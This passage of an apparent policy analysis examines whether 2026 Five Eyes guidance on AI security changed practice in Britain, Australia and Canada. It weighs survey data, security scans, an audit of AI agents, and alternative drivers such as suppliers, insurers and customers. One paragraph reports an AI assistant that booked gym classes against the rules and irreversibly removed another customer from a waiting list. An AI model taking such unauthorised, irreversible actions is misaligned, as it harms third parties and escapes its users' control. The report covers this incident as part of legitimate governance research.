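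ASD also scans government systems itself and sends each body a quarterly report. The share of federal email domains with effective protection against forged messages rose from 5 per cent in 2018 to 85 per cent by May 2025. This is the largest measured improvement in the evidence here, and it involves a simple setting that an outsider can check. But a few bodies with many domains produced the last big jump, and only 52 per cent of bodies had protected nearly all their domains. Encryption on government websites, which the same scans cover, stayed at about a third of servers, so checking and reporting seem to help most when the repair is easy.

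The yearly series may soon end. In October 2026 ASD launched ASD Essentials, a successor to the Essential Eight, though both frameworks remain in place for now. The new framework has separate chapters for office systems, industrial systems and cloud services. According to iTnews' *ASD’s Essential Eight replacement moves away from maturity ladder*, organisations will report area by area. That may describe their security better but will make comparison with earlier years harder.

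### How the evidence does on the four tests

No source here passes all four tests for evidence that the guidance changed practice.

| Evidence | Baseline | Comparison group | Measure of practice | Link to the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT's survey of businesses | None for AI before 2025 | None | What businesses report | No published question on the AI texts |
| DSIT's survey of security firms | None | None | What suppliers report | Names the British code and the European standard |
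| Staufer and colleagues | Only for the May 2026 guidance | Five Chinese developers | Public documents | None |
| Scans for Ollama servers | One earlier count | 130 countries, but no rates | Direct observation | None |
| Essential Eight | Three years of results | None published | Survey answers, plus scans of some settings | Strong, but for different and partly compulsory controls |

The scans provide the best measure of deployment practice, but they don't connect it to the guidance. The survey of security firms has the strongest link to the guidance but doesn't measure what the firms' clients do. Combining the two sources doesn't fill these gaps because they cover different organisations.

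Neither the surveys nor the audit covers a practice distinctive enough to trace to the May 2026 guidance, such as holding agents' log-deletion requests for review.

### Other reasons for similar practice

Even if a later survey found that companies in Britain, Canada and Australia restrict their AI agents in much the same way, the guidance would be only one of several possible explanations.

The strongest alternative explanation for any convergence is probably the influence of a few suppliers. Almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models, and 20 of the 30 connect to tools through the same technical standard, the Model Context Protocol. In DSIT's survey, 38 per cent of businesses said that security was not a major concern when they bought software because they bought from established companies. A change in one large supplier's default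 settings could therefore alter practice in many countries at once.

Products that share a model can still have different safeguards. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before a purchase, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, runs without interruption once started.

Insurers are a weaker candidate for now. Almost half of British businesses have some cover for cyber risks, but only 10 per cent have a policy specifically for them. One charity told DSIT's interviewers that without a Cyber Essentials certificate, insurance would be "prohibitively expensive". That pressure concerns general controls, though, and no interviewee DSIT quotes describes an insurer asking about AI.

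Customers' demands are growing faster. The share of large British businesses that require a security certificate from suppliers rose from 21 to 41 per cent in a year, and the share that require Cyber Essentials rose from 10 to 26 per cent. The share that hold Cyber Essentials themselves rose from 21 to 35 per cent in the same year. The samples are small, with fewer than 200 large businesses a year, but DSIT considers these increases statistically significant. One large property company now insists on the stricter version of Cyber Essentials because outside auditors check it.

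The AI guidance cannot yet spread in this way, because there is no certificate for a customer to ask for. According to a ministerial answer on the UK Parliament website, ETSI is preparing a document on how to assess conformity with its AI standard. If certificates follow, customers who ask for them may do more to spread the standard in a year than publicity could, but they would not be spreading the stricter advice of May 2026.

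Incidents also change behaviour, or at least how much attention businesses give to security. Several businesses told DSIT's interviewers that attacks in the news had made their boards take security more seriously. Yet the share of businesses that train their staff in security stayed at 19 per cent. For AI agents, incidents and guidance have arrived together. ASD recommended the Five Eyes guidance in its July account of the OpenAI test. It issued another reminder in August, after an AI assistant had booked gym classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agent could not undo the removal. A company that tightened its agents' permissions that month might have been responding to the guidance, the news, or both.

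This makes the explanations hard to separate, and they may depend on one another. Guidance can tell a worried board what to do, and an insurer or a customer can copy questions from it. The guidance would then have had an effect, but only where something else had created demand for it.

### What is shown at each level

Official texts have converged. For example, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the June 2026 call to action gave companies in all five countries the same five steps.

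The evidence that binding rules have converged is much weaker. Several European countries now have the same national standard on AI security, but companies need not follow it. Australia's compulsory controls bind only part of the federal government. They cover office computers and include little on what an AI agent may do.

The evidence here neither shows nor rules out convergence in practice between countries. The British survey covers private businesses and charities and includes a question about AI security, while the Australian one covers government bodies and reports on eight general controls, so their percentages are not comparable. Within Britain, one round of answers cannot show a trend. The audit of agents shows that products differ widely in their safeguards, even when they run on the same models.

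Security outcomes are even harder to assess. According to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026), Australia's cyber security centre responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to June 2026, up from 1,253 the year before. Incidents against national security or the most important systems fell from 50 to 23. In Britain, 43 per cent of businesses reported a breach or attack in 2025, the same share as a year earlier. The Australian figures count incidents that an agency handled, while the British figure counts businesses that noticed any breach or attack, mostly fraudulent emails. A rise in either could mean more attacks, better detection or more willingness to report. Neither country's figures separate out incidents involving an organisation's own AI systems, which the deployment guidance is meant to prevent.

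Britain is the most likely place for a first real measurement. Ipsos usually does its interviews in the autumn, and the government is already using the 2025 answers to decide whether businesses need more guidance on AI. If Ipsos asks a new sample the same AI questions in late 2026, DSIT will have figures from before and after the guidance on agents. Those figures would be far more useful if Ipsos added a few questions about agents' permissions and the same questions were asked in one other country.
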